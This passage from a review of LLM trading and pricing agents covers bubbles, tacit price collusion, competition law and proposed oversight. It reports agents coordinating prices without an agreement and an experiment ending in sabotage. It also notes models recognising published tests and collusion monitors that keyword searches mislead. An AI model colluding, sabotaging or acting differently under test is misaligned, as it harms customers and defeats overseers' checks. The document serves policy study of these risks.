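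Human investors are also known for trading too much. In early runs, the agents took quick, tiny profits that trading fees wiped out, so Nof1 rewrote the prompt to encourage fewer and larger trades. Other errors look less human. When Nof1 listed prices from newest to oldest, several models read them in the opposite order, even though the prompt explained the order, and mistook rises for falls.

Similar contests have had similar results. ThinkAdvisor cites a count of 11 such contests, only two of which had a profitable median model, and points out that most human fund managers also trail the market. That comparison is too favorable to the models, because a fund can trail the market and still make money.

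### Thousands of agents, and a human comparison

A much larger record comes from a company that runs trading agents. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes 3,505 accounts that traded 12 cryptocurrency tokens with their users' real money for 21 days in early 2026. Every agent ran on the same Qwen model, though users could change its settings and give it instructions. The market charged 2.3% per trade, and only 16% of the accounts ended in profit.

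On one day, 1,544 of the 3,454 active agents bought the same token within an hour. Such crowding is expected in a market where all the agents run on the same model, although human traders also rush into fashionable tokens. The agents' holdings also grew more alike, with the overlap between a typical pair rising from 30% to 47%. Some of that increase may be due to the rules, because the organisers regularly removed the weakest token, which left fewer to choose from.

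The company's next group of agents began trading in June 2026. Barton and colleagues compared the agents' results with those of small traders on a real exchange over the same few days in August. Such comparisons with people are rare.

| | AI agents | Human traders |
|---|---|---|
| Trades closed at a profit | 41% | 50% |
| Accounts in profit over a week | 15% | 53% |
| Bets on a rising price | 78% | 60% |
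| Median holding time | 2.05 hours | 2.18 hours |

The agents did worse than the human traders, even though most of them traded with imaginary money and avoided some of the costs of real trading. The comparison is rough because the human sample came from the exchange's leaderboard, which may leave out people who lost their money and stopped trading, and the agents' figures cover only 353 trades.

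These agents also chased trends, as agents did in the forecasting and asset-market experiments. They bought assets that had just risen sharply about 2.5 times as often as they would have if they had picked at random from what was available. On average, the prices of those assets did not keep rising over the next four hours.

The way the program presented the market explains part of this. Agents saw a short list that included the three assets with the largest gains. They chose the third-ranked asset about 1.75 times as often as the fourth, which had gained almost as much but was not on the list. The data that agents saw also had a large effect on the prices they set in experiments by Bichler and colleagues.

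The evidence is less clear on whether agents sell winners too early and keep losers, as they did slightly in Ouyang and Sui's simulated market. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) cites research in which leading models showed this habit when asked which of two investments to sell. In Barton and colleagues' records, the price rose at least 3% within a day of purchase for 43% of positions, yet about half of those positions closed at a loss. Agents may have held some of them until the gain disappeared. But they typically sold after about two hours, so in other cases the price may have risen only after they sold.

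In a recalculation of past trades, selling automatically after a 2% loss or a 4% gain beat the agents' own judgement by an average of 0.39% of the position, though not by enough to make a profit. A stronger model might help less than this rule. Barton and colleagues replayed 416 recorded situations with three leading models and found no measurable difference in the quality of their decisions. In Project Deal, however, the stronger model clearly got better prices. Skill may improve results more reliably in bargaining than in short-term price forecasting.

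### Petrol stations that changed how they set prices

The best field test of whether the collusion seen in the laboratory also occurs in real markets involves older pricing software rather than language models. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied German petrol stations, which gained wide access to such software around 2017. No public list showed which stations used it, so the researchers inferred this from sudden shifts in a station's pricing behaviour, such as much more frequent price changes.

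Stations with no local competitor did not raise their margins after adopting the software. Where two stations competed, margins stayed the same if only one adopted it but rose if both did (by 28% in a 2020 version of the paper). If the software had been better at judging demand, lone stations should have gained too. The increase also took about a year to appear, which suggests that the programs gradually learned not to undercut each other.

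This matches the laboratory results in two respects. Q-learning programs also needed time to reach high prices, and in several experiments with language models, prices were lower when the two sellers used different kinds of agent. The study also compares stations before and after they handed their pricing over to software, which gives it a human baseline that most of the agent trials lack.

The researchers inferred which stations had adopted the software, and could not see how it worked or whether competing stations bought it from the same supplier. A shared supplier could keep prices high without any learning, for example by giving both stations similar advice. The result also does not carry over directly to LLM agents, which reached high prices much faster in the laboratory.

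## What do the findings imply for overseeing markets with AI agents?

Suppose the pricing programs at two petrol stations learn not to undercut each other, even though the two firms never discuss prices. Drivers pay more, as they would if the firms had formed a cartel, but probably nobody has broken competition law.

### Why the law looks for an agreement

Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Article 101 of the EU's main treaty prohibits anticompetitive agreements and "concerted practices", in which firms knowingly coordinate without reaching a full agreement. Neither law stops a seller from watching its rivals' prices and deciding for itself how to respond. Competition depends on that freedom, which also lets a shop match a rival's price cut. A court that banned such responses would have to work out what price the seller should charge instead.

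LLM agents can therefore keep prices high without doing what these laws prohibit. In the pricing experiments, they exchanged no messages and saw only prices, sales and profits. Bichler and colleagues avoid the term "algorithmic collusion" because "collusion" has a specific meaning in competition law.

Investigators who look for threats and punishments may find few, even in markets where agents keep profits high. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee 2026) put four sellers into a larger version of the market that Fish and colleagues used. The agents ran on the cheapest model from each of four developers, with as little reasoning as possible. Markets of four Claude agents captured 79% of the extra profit that sellers could gain by pricing jointly, and markets of four Gemini agents captured 72%. But across all of Lee's markets, after the first 30 periods, Claude agents answered a new undercut with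 a price cut only 18% of the time, and Gemini agents 22%.

Laws against the abuse of market power don't require an agreement, but they fit the problem poorly. *Article 102 Now Counts the Pricing Algorithm* (2026), from the partly AI-written news site The Culled Criterion, reports that EU guidelines of September 2026 treat shared pricing algorithms as possible evidence that several firms hold a dominant position together. Those guidelines concern conduct that shuts out rivals, so a high price alone would not break them. CalMatters' *Newsom signs anti-monopoly bill after bruising legislative battle* (2026) reports that California prosecutors can now sue individual businesses over anticompetitive conduct. It is unclear whether that would help against two sellers when neither is a monopolist.

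### Competitors that use the same software

US enforcers have more grounds to act when competitors share a pricing tool. Daniel Glad, who leads criminal antitrust enforcement at the Justice Department, discussed such cases in *Old Crime, New Code*, a speech in May 2026. His main example was RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. Under a November 2025 settlement, RealPage can still sell software that recommends prices, but it may use only rental data at least 12 months old, may not report rents for any area smaller than a state, and must accept a court-appointed monitor.

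In these cases, courts ask whether the competitors agreed among themselves or merely bought the same product. A Seattle court let a case against the software company Yardi proceed in 2024, but other courts dismissed two cases about hotel pricing, mainly because the plaintiffs had not alleged an agreement among the hotels.

Glad would ask the same question about a language model. If two competitors give it confidential data, and each understands that its data will shape the prices recommended to the other, they could be fixing prices through the model. He added that firms cannot avoid responsibility by leaving the coordination to an AI agent, because intent "travels with the human decision to contribute to and rely on the system".

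But Glad also accepted that Section 1 requires a meeting of minds. Two firms that buy their agents separately, share no confidential data and end up with high prices fall outside most of what he described. According to the law firm A&O Shearman, no court has yet tested how criminal law applies to pricing algorithms. A 2015 case involving them ended in a plea deal.

Some states have passed their own laws. A California law in force since January 2026 covers "common pricing algorithms", which it defines as tools that two or more people use and that process competitors' data, according to PYMNTS's *States Accelerate Crackdown on Algorithmic Pricing, Raising Compliance Stakes*. Two shops whose agents run on the same model and read each other's prices might well be using such a tool. But the statute, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 16729* (2025), bans using one only as part of a contract,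 combination or conspiracy. A separate provision bans coercing others into adopting the tool's prices. The law also makes conspiracies easier to allege. According to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, a complaint no longer has to include facts that tend to rule out independent action.

A New York law on pricing algorithms covers only rental property (Baker McKenzie, 2025), and Connecticut has a similar ban for rents. Other recent state laws, including those in Maryland and New Jersey, address a different problem by restricting prices tailored to a customer's personal data.

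### Warnings from other authorities

Competition authorities elsewhere have so far mostly issued warnings. Xinhua's *Singapore watchdog flags AI risks to competition, consumers* (2026) reports that Singapore's regulator is concerned AI systems could learn to coordinate prices. The head of Austria's authority told a conference in December that monitoring competition becomes more important as people depend more on AI, according to trend's *Neue Gefahr* (2026). France's Autorité de la concurrence noted in *AI agents* that collusion could become a risk in online shopping if agents start to negotiate prices.

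Financial authorities worry more about agents acting alike. The Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulators, warned in 2024 that widespread use of the same models and data could make firms' trading more alike. The Bank of England warned in 2025 that firms relying on similar models could take similar positions and make a market shock worse. The crowding among real trading agents described in the previous section is a small example of this.

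### Testing agents together before release

Developers who test one agent at a time can miss problems that appear only in groups. Gemini-3-Flash forecast perfectly among copies of itself but joined the bubble when the agents around it followed the trend. Knudsen (2026), in *Testet KI-agenters «samarbeidsevner»*, reports that an Anthropic experiment on how well agents work together led to price coordination and sabotage. Developers could therefore run agents together in simulated markets before releasing them.

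The main difficulty is the number of tests needed. With 15 models and six places in a market, there are 38,760 possible mixes. Lee tested 11 of the 35 possible mixes of four models across four sellers, which took 176,000 calls to the models. None of those markets had three sellers on one model and one on another. Each mix also needs many runs. In the mixed forecasting market of Saxena and colleagues, 12% of runs produced a bubble with large swings mainly in the second half. If that is the true rate, there is a 28% chance that none of ten test runs would show this kind of bubble, and it would take 24 runs to bring that chance below 5%.

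A developer cannot know which other agents its agent will meet, so a practical test would probably use a fixed set of opponents, including copies of the agent, a seller that keeps undercutting its rivals and a group of trend-followers. The tests would also have to change regularly, because some models can recognise a published experiment from its instructions.

### Auditing and certifying the whole set-up

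Bichler and colleagues conclude that auditors should examine the whole deployment set-up as well as the model and prompt, because the same Gemini model set prices far above cost in one set-up and barely above it in another. An auditor would need to know what data the agent receives and in what form, what it remembers, how often it acts and what its objective is. Keppo and colleagues suggest that authorities reviewing a merger should ask whether it would give pricing agents the same objectives, such as the same degree of patience.

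Firms may object that an audit would expose trade secrets. An audit also describes an agent only on the day it is done, and changing a few lines of the prompt can change prices substantially. Firms could instead keep dated copies of each set-up, which would be cheaper and would let an authority reconstruct what an agent had been told if someone complained.

Certification would go further and let an agent set prices or trade only after it had passed a standard test. No experiment has tested whether this would work. A certificate would have to apply to one version of a model in one set-up, since moving from Llama 3.1 to Llama 3.3 almost eliminated mispricing in one asset market. Frequent recertification would be expensive, which could push firms towards a few approved agents and worsen the concentration that worries financial authorities.

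The supply of agents is already concentrated. According to the Autorité de la concurrence's *Opinion 26-A-05 of July 17, 2026* (2026), OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together held more than 84% of the global market for AI agents in May 2026. That figure covers agents of every kind, so their share of the market for pricing or trading agents could be quite different.

### Limiting what sellers know about each other

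Sellers that know less about their rivals may find it harder to keep prices high. Keppo and colleagues found that hiding one seller's prices from the other removed about two-thirds of the price increase with DeepSeek agents, but only about a quarter with GPT-5-mini. They call the DeepSeek result direct evidence for the theory behind the RealPage case.

That conclusion seems too strong, because the experiment hid posted prices from one seller, whereas the RealPage settlement restricts confidential data that many landlords supplied to one company. Comparing LLM agents with and without a shared pool of confidential data would match the settlement more closely, but nobody has done this.

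A rule that hid posted prices would also hurt customers, who need those prices to compare shops. The French authority wants to make such comparisons easier. It would be better to restrict confidential data, but that data can also have more than one use. Keppo and colleagues note that rental records show both what competing landlords charge and what tenants are willing to pay. They also cite research in which limiting firms' data about customers left customers worse off.

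### Instructions in the prompt

Ouyang and Sui suggest that regulators could require "cognitive guardrails", instructions in the prompt that discourage habits such as extrapolating price rises. These instructions are easy to add, and some of them reduced overpricing a lot in the markets Ouyang and Sui ran. But fewer than half of the guardrails they tested had a clear effect.

Experiments conflict on whether telling AI agents not to collude works. In an experiment by Keppo and colleagues, telling GPT-5 mini agents to avoid collusion brought prices down almost to cost. *Institutional AI* (2026) tested a similar ban in markets where two sellers chose how much of two goods to produce, and could collude by each leaving one good to the other. According to Lee's summary, the ban did not reduce collusion. GPT-5 mini was one of the three models in the second experiment, so a difference in models may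 not explain the conflict. An instruction to avoid collusion may be easier to interpret when an agent only has to choose a price than when it has to decide which goods to produce.

Keppo and colleagues raise a more basic objection, that firms have little reason to add an instruction that lowers their profits and that an authority may be unable to check whether they have added it. Guardrails against bubbles might meet less resistance, because traders lose money in crashes. But a trader who expects to sell before the crash would still have a reason to remove them.

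### Watching prices and halting trade

An authority or a marketplace could instead monitor what agents do and intervene. *Institutional AI* tested a system with public, machine-readable rules, software that enforces them while the market runs, and a tamper-evident log of what happened. The system reduced collusion compared with both the prompt ban and no rules.

It is harder to tell when a price is too high outside a simulation. Garra's hidden penalty worked because the program had the competitive price. Profits can also be an unreliable sign of overpricing. In Lee's markets of four GPT agents, the average price was 2.62, well above the 2.05 that colluding sellers would have charged to maximise their joint profit. So many customers stopped buying that the sellers earned less than they would have under normal competition. A monitor that looked only for high profits would have missed these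 prices.

The agents' logs may help less than enforcers hope, because searching them for words about collusion could lead an investigator to suspect the wrong sellers. Glad argues that automation makes collusion easier to prove, since every query to a pricing assistant leaves a record. Lee searched agents' notes for words such as "collude" and "collusion", and found them in 34% of the notes by DeepSeek agents but only 0.1% of those by GPT agents. Yet markets of DeepSeek agents had the lowest average price of the four single-model markets, and markets of GPT agents had the highest. DeepSeek agents described their prices as tacit collusion when those prices were close to the competitive level.

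Stock exchanges already halt trading when prices move too far. In the United States, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% in a day. The International Monetary Fund suggested in 2024 that authorities and exchanges review such safeguards in light of AI trading. A pause gives people time to calm down, check the news and find buyers. An LLM agent doesn't need to calm down, and if it receives the same price history after the pause, it is likely to act much as it would have before. A halt might still help if people used the time to change the agents' instructions or switch them off. None of the bubble experiments described earlier tested a trading halt.

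### Would more variety help?

Competition and financial authorities both have reasons to want more variety among AI agents. Keppo and colleagues recommend it to prevent collusion, since prices fell when sellers differed in patience, data or type of program. But in the forecasting experiment by Saxena and colleagues, mixing six models made it hard to predict whether a bubble would form.

Lee's results weaken the case for variety even among sellers. The table shows what share of the extra profit from joint pricing the sellers captured, where 0% is normal competition and 100% is the joint maximum. The middle column averages the same models' results when each competed only with copies of itself. The competitive price is 1.33.

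| Models in the market | Extra profit captured | Same models on their own | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini and Claude | 92% | 76% | 2.08 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 73% | 48% | 1.82 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 33% | 52% | 1.56 |
| Claude and GPT | −4% | 32% | 1.55 |
| All four | 2% | 40% | 1.41 |

Mixing models raised profits when Gemini was paired with Claude or DeepSeek, and lowered them in the other three mixed markets, including the one with all four models. Gemini agents always opened at 3.00 and settled higher than Claude or DeepSeek agents, which helped keep prices high in those two pairings. On average, the mixed markets were not significantly less collusive than the single-model ones. Lee considers the fall in the four-model market significant, but it is one of seven comparisons, and none of the seven differences is significant after a standard correction for multiple comparisons.

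The two kinds of market also respond differently to a single agent that behaves unlike the others. Sellers can keep prices high only if nobody keeps taking their customers, so one seller that persistently undercuts the others can bring prices down. But one careful forecaster among several trend-followers cannot stop a bubble and earns nothing by trying.

A rule that firms must use different models would therefore target the wrong thing in both markets. Among sellers, an agent that keeps undercutting its rivals helps, whatever model it runs on. Among traders, it would probably help to have some who recognise an overpriced asset and can keep selling it, which requires enough shares or permission to sell borrowed ones. Financial authorities may still want to limit how many traders rely on one model, because a fault in it would affect them all at once, though a market with a mix of models would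 not necessarily be calm.

### Rules designed for people

Some existing safeguards depend on habits that AI agents may not share. A reputation system works if cheated buyers go elsewhere and sellers know this. In the repair market, GPT-5.1 buyers could recognise sellers that had cheated them, but kept buying from them once prices were low. A seller's past conduct is also a weaker guide to its future conduct if the seller's owner can change its model or prompt overnight.

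Signals that people trust can also become unreliable when sellers are AI agents. Human buyers trusted sellers with equal mark-ups, but Claude sellers set equal mark-ups and still did only the small repair. Making sellers liable for failed repairs worked better with both people and agents, although it did not stop overcharging.

The format of a market may need to change. LLM agents did better in a call market than in the continuous double auction that usually suits people best, though the unusual rules of the auction tested may explain the difference. Market operators would need to retest each rule with agents alone and with people and agents together, because agents may learn to exploit signals that people trust.

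### Who is responsible when nobody intended the outcome?

Glad's position is that when there is an agreement, a firm cannot defend itself by saying "the model did it", and engineers and managers could face charges if their own conduct breaks the law. When agents arrive at high prices without an agreement, there may be no offence to charge anyone with, which leaves the question of who should have a duty to prevent those prices.

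The firm that deploys an agent chooses its objective, data and prompt, and profits from the prices it sets. The firm's responsibility is even clearer in the commercial systems Bichler and colleagues mention, where the agent prepares a price change and a person approves it. But a firm cannot see how its rivals have set up their agents, and may not realise that its own price is above the competitive level.

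The developer knows more about how the model behaves across many customers, and is best placed to test an update before it reaches them all. In Lee's single-model markets, Claude agents captured 79% of the extra profit and DeepSeek agents captured 24% with the same prompt and data, so the choice of model matters. But the developer doesn't decide which markets customers enter or what the agents see there.

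A marketplace operator can see every seller's price and change the rules. Keppo and colleagues cite research showing that platforms can undermine collusion by directing customers to cheaper sellers. But an operator that takes a percentage of each sale may not want to, since higher prices can increase its income.

It therefore seems reasonable to make developers responsible for testing new versions, firms for how they set up their agents and for their records, and operators for watching the whole market. But this would not settle how to split a penalty among the sellers. In Lee's mixed markets, Gemini agents kept the price high, while Claude and DeepSeek agents priced a few cents lower and earned more. A penalty for keeping the price high would fall on a seller that gained less than its rivals, and a penalty based on profits would fall mainly on sellers that had only followed.

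### Is the evidence too thin for new rules?

Nearly all of this evidence comes from simulations with a handful of sellers, a fixed demand formula and no new competitors. Most results rest on 20 runs or fewer, often with models that have already been replaced. Researchers also chose the agents' objectives and data. Keppo and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows whether real firms would make their agents more or less alike, and call for field evidence.

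New rules could also discourage agents that make markets more competitive. One of the set-ups that Bichler and colleagues tested earned more than standard learning programs by undercutting them on price. The Autorité de la concurrence considers it too early for definitive scenarios about AI agents. It recommends fully enforcing existing law and, where more is needed, starting with non-binding guidance.

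The experiments show that agents can reach high prices without an agreement, which current law mostly does not prohibit. As Keppo and colleagues argue, high prices harm customers however the sellers arrived at them. The sceptics are right that these experiments cannot predict how much prices will rise in a real market. The study of German petrol stations suggests that the effect is not limited to the laboratory, though the software there was older and its workings were unknown.

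Some of the proposed measures need stronger evidence than others. Keeping records of how agents are set up and testing agents together would be useful even if most markets were competitive, and would produce the field evidence that sceptics ask for. Authorities should know more before they require firms to use different models, because mixing models raised prices in some experiments.
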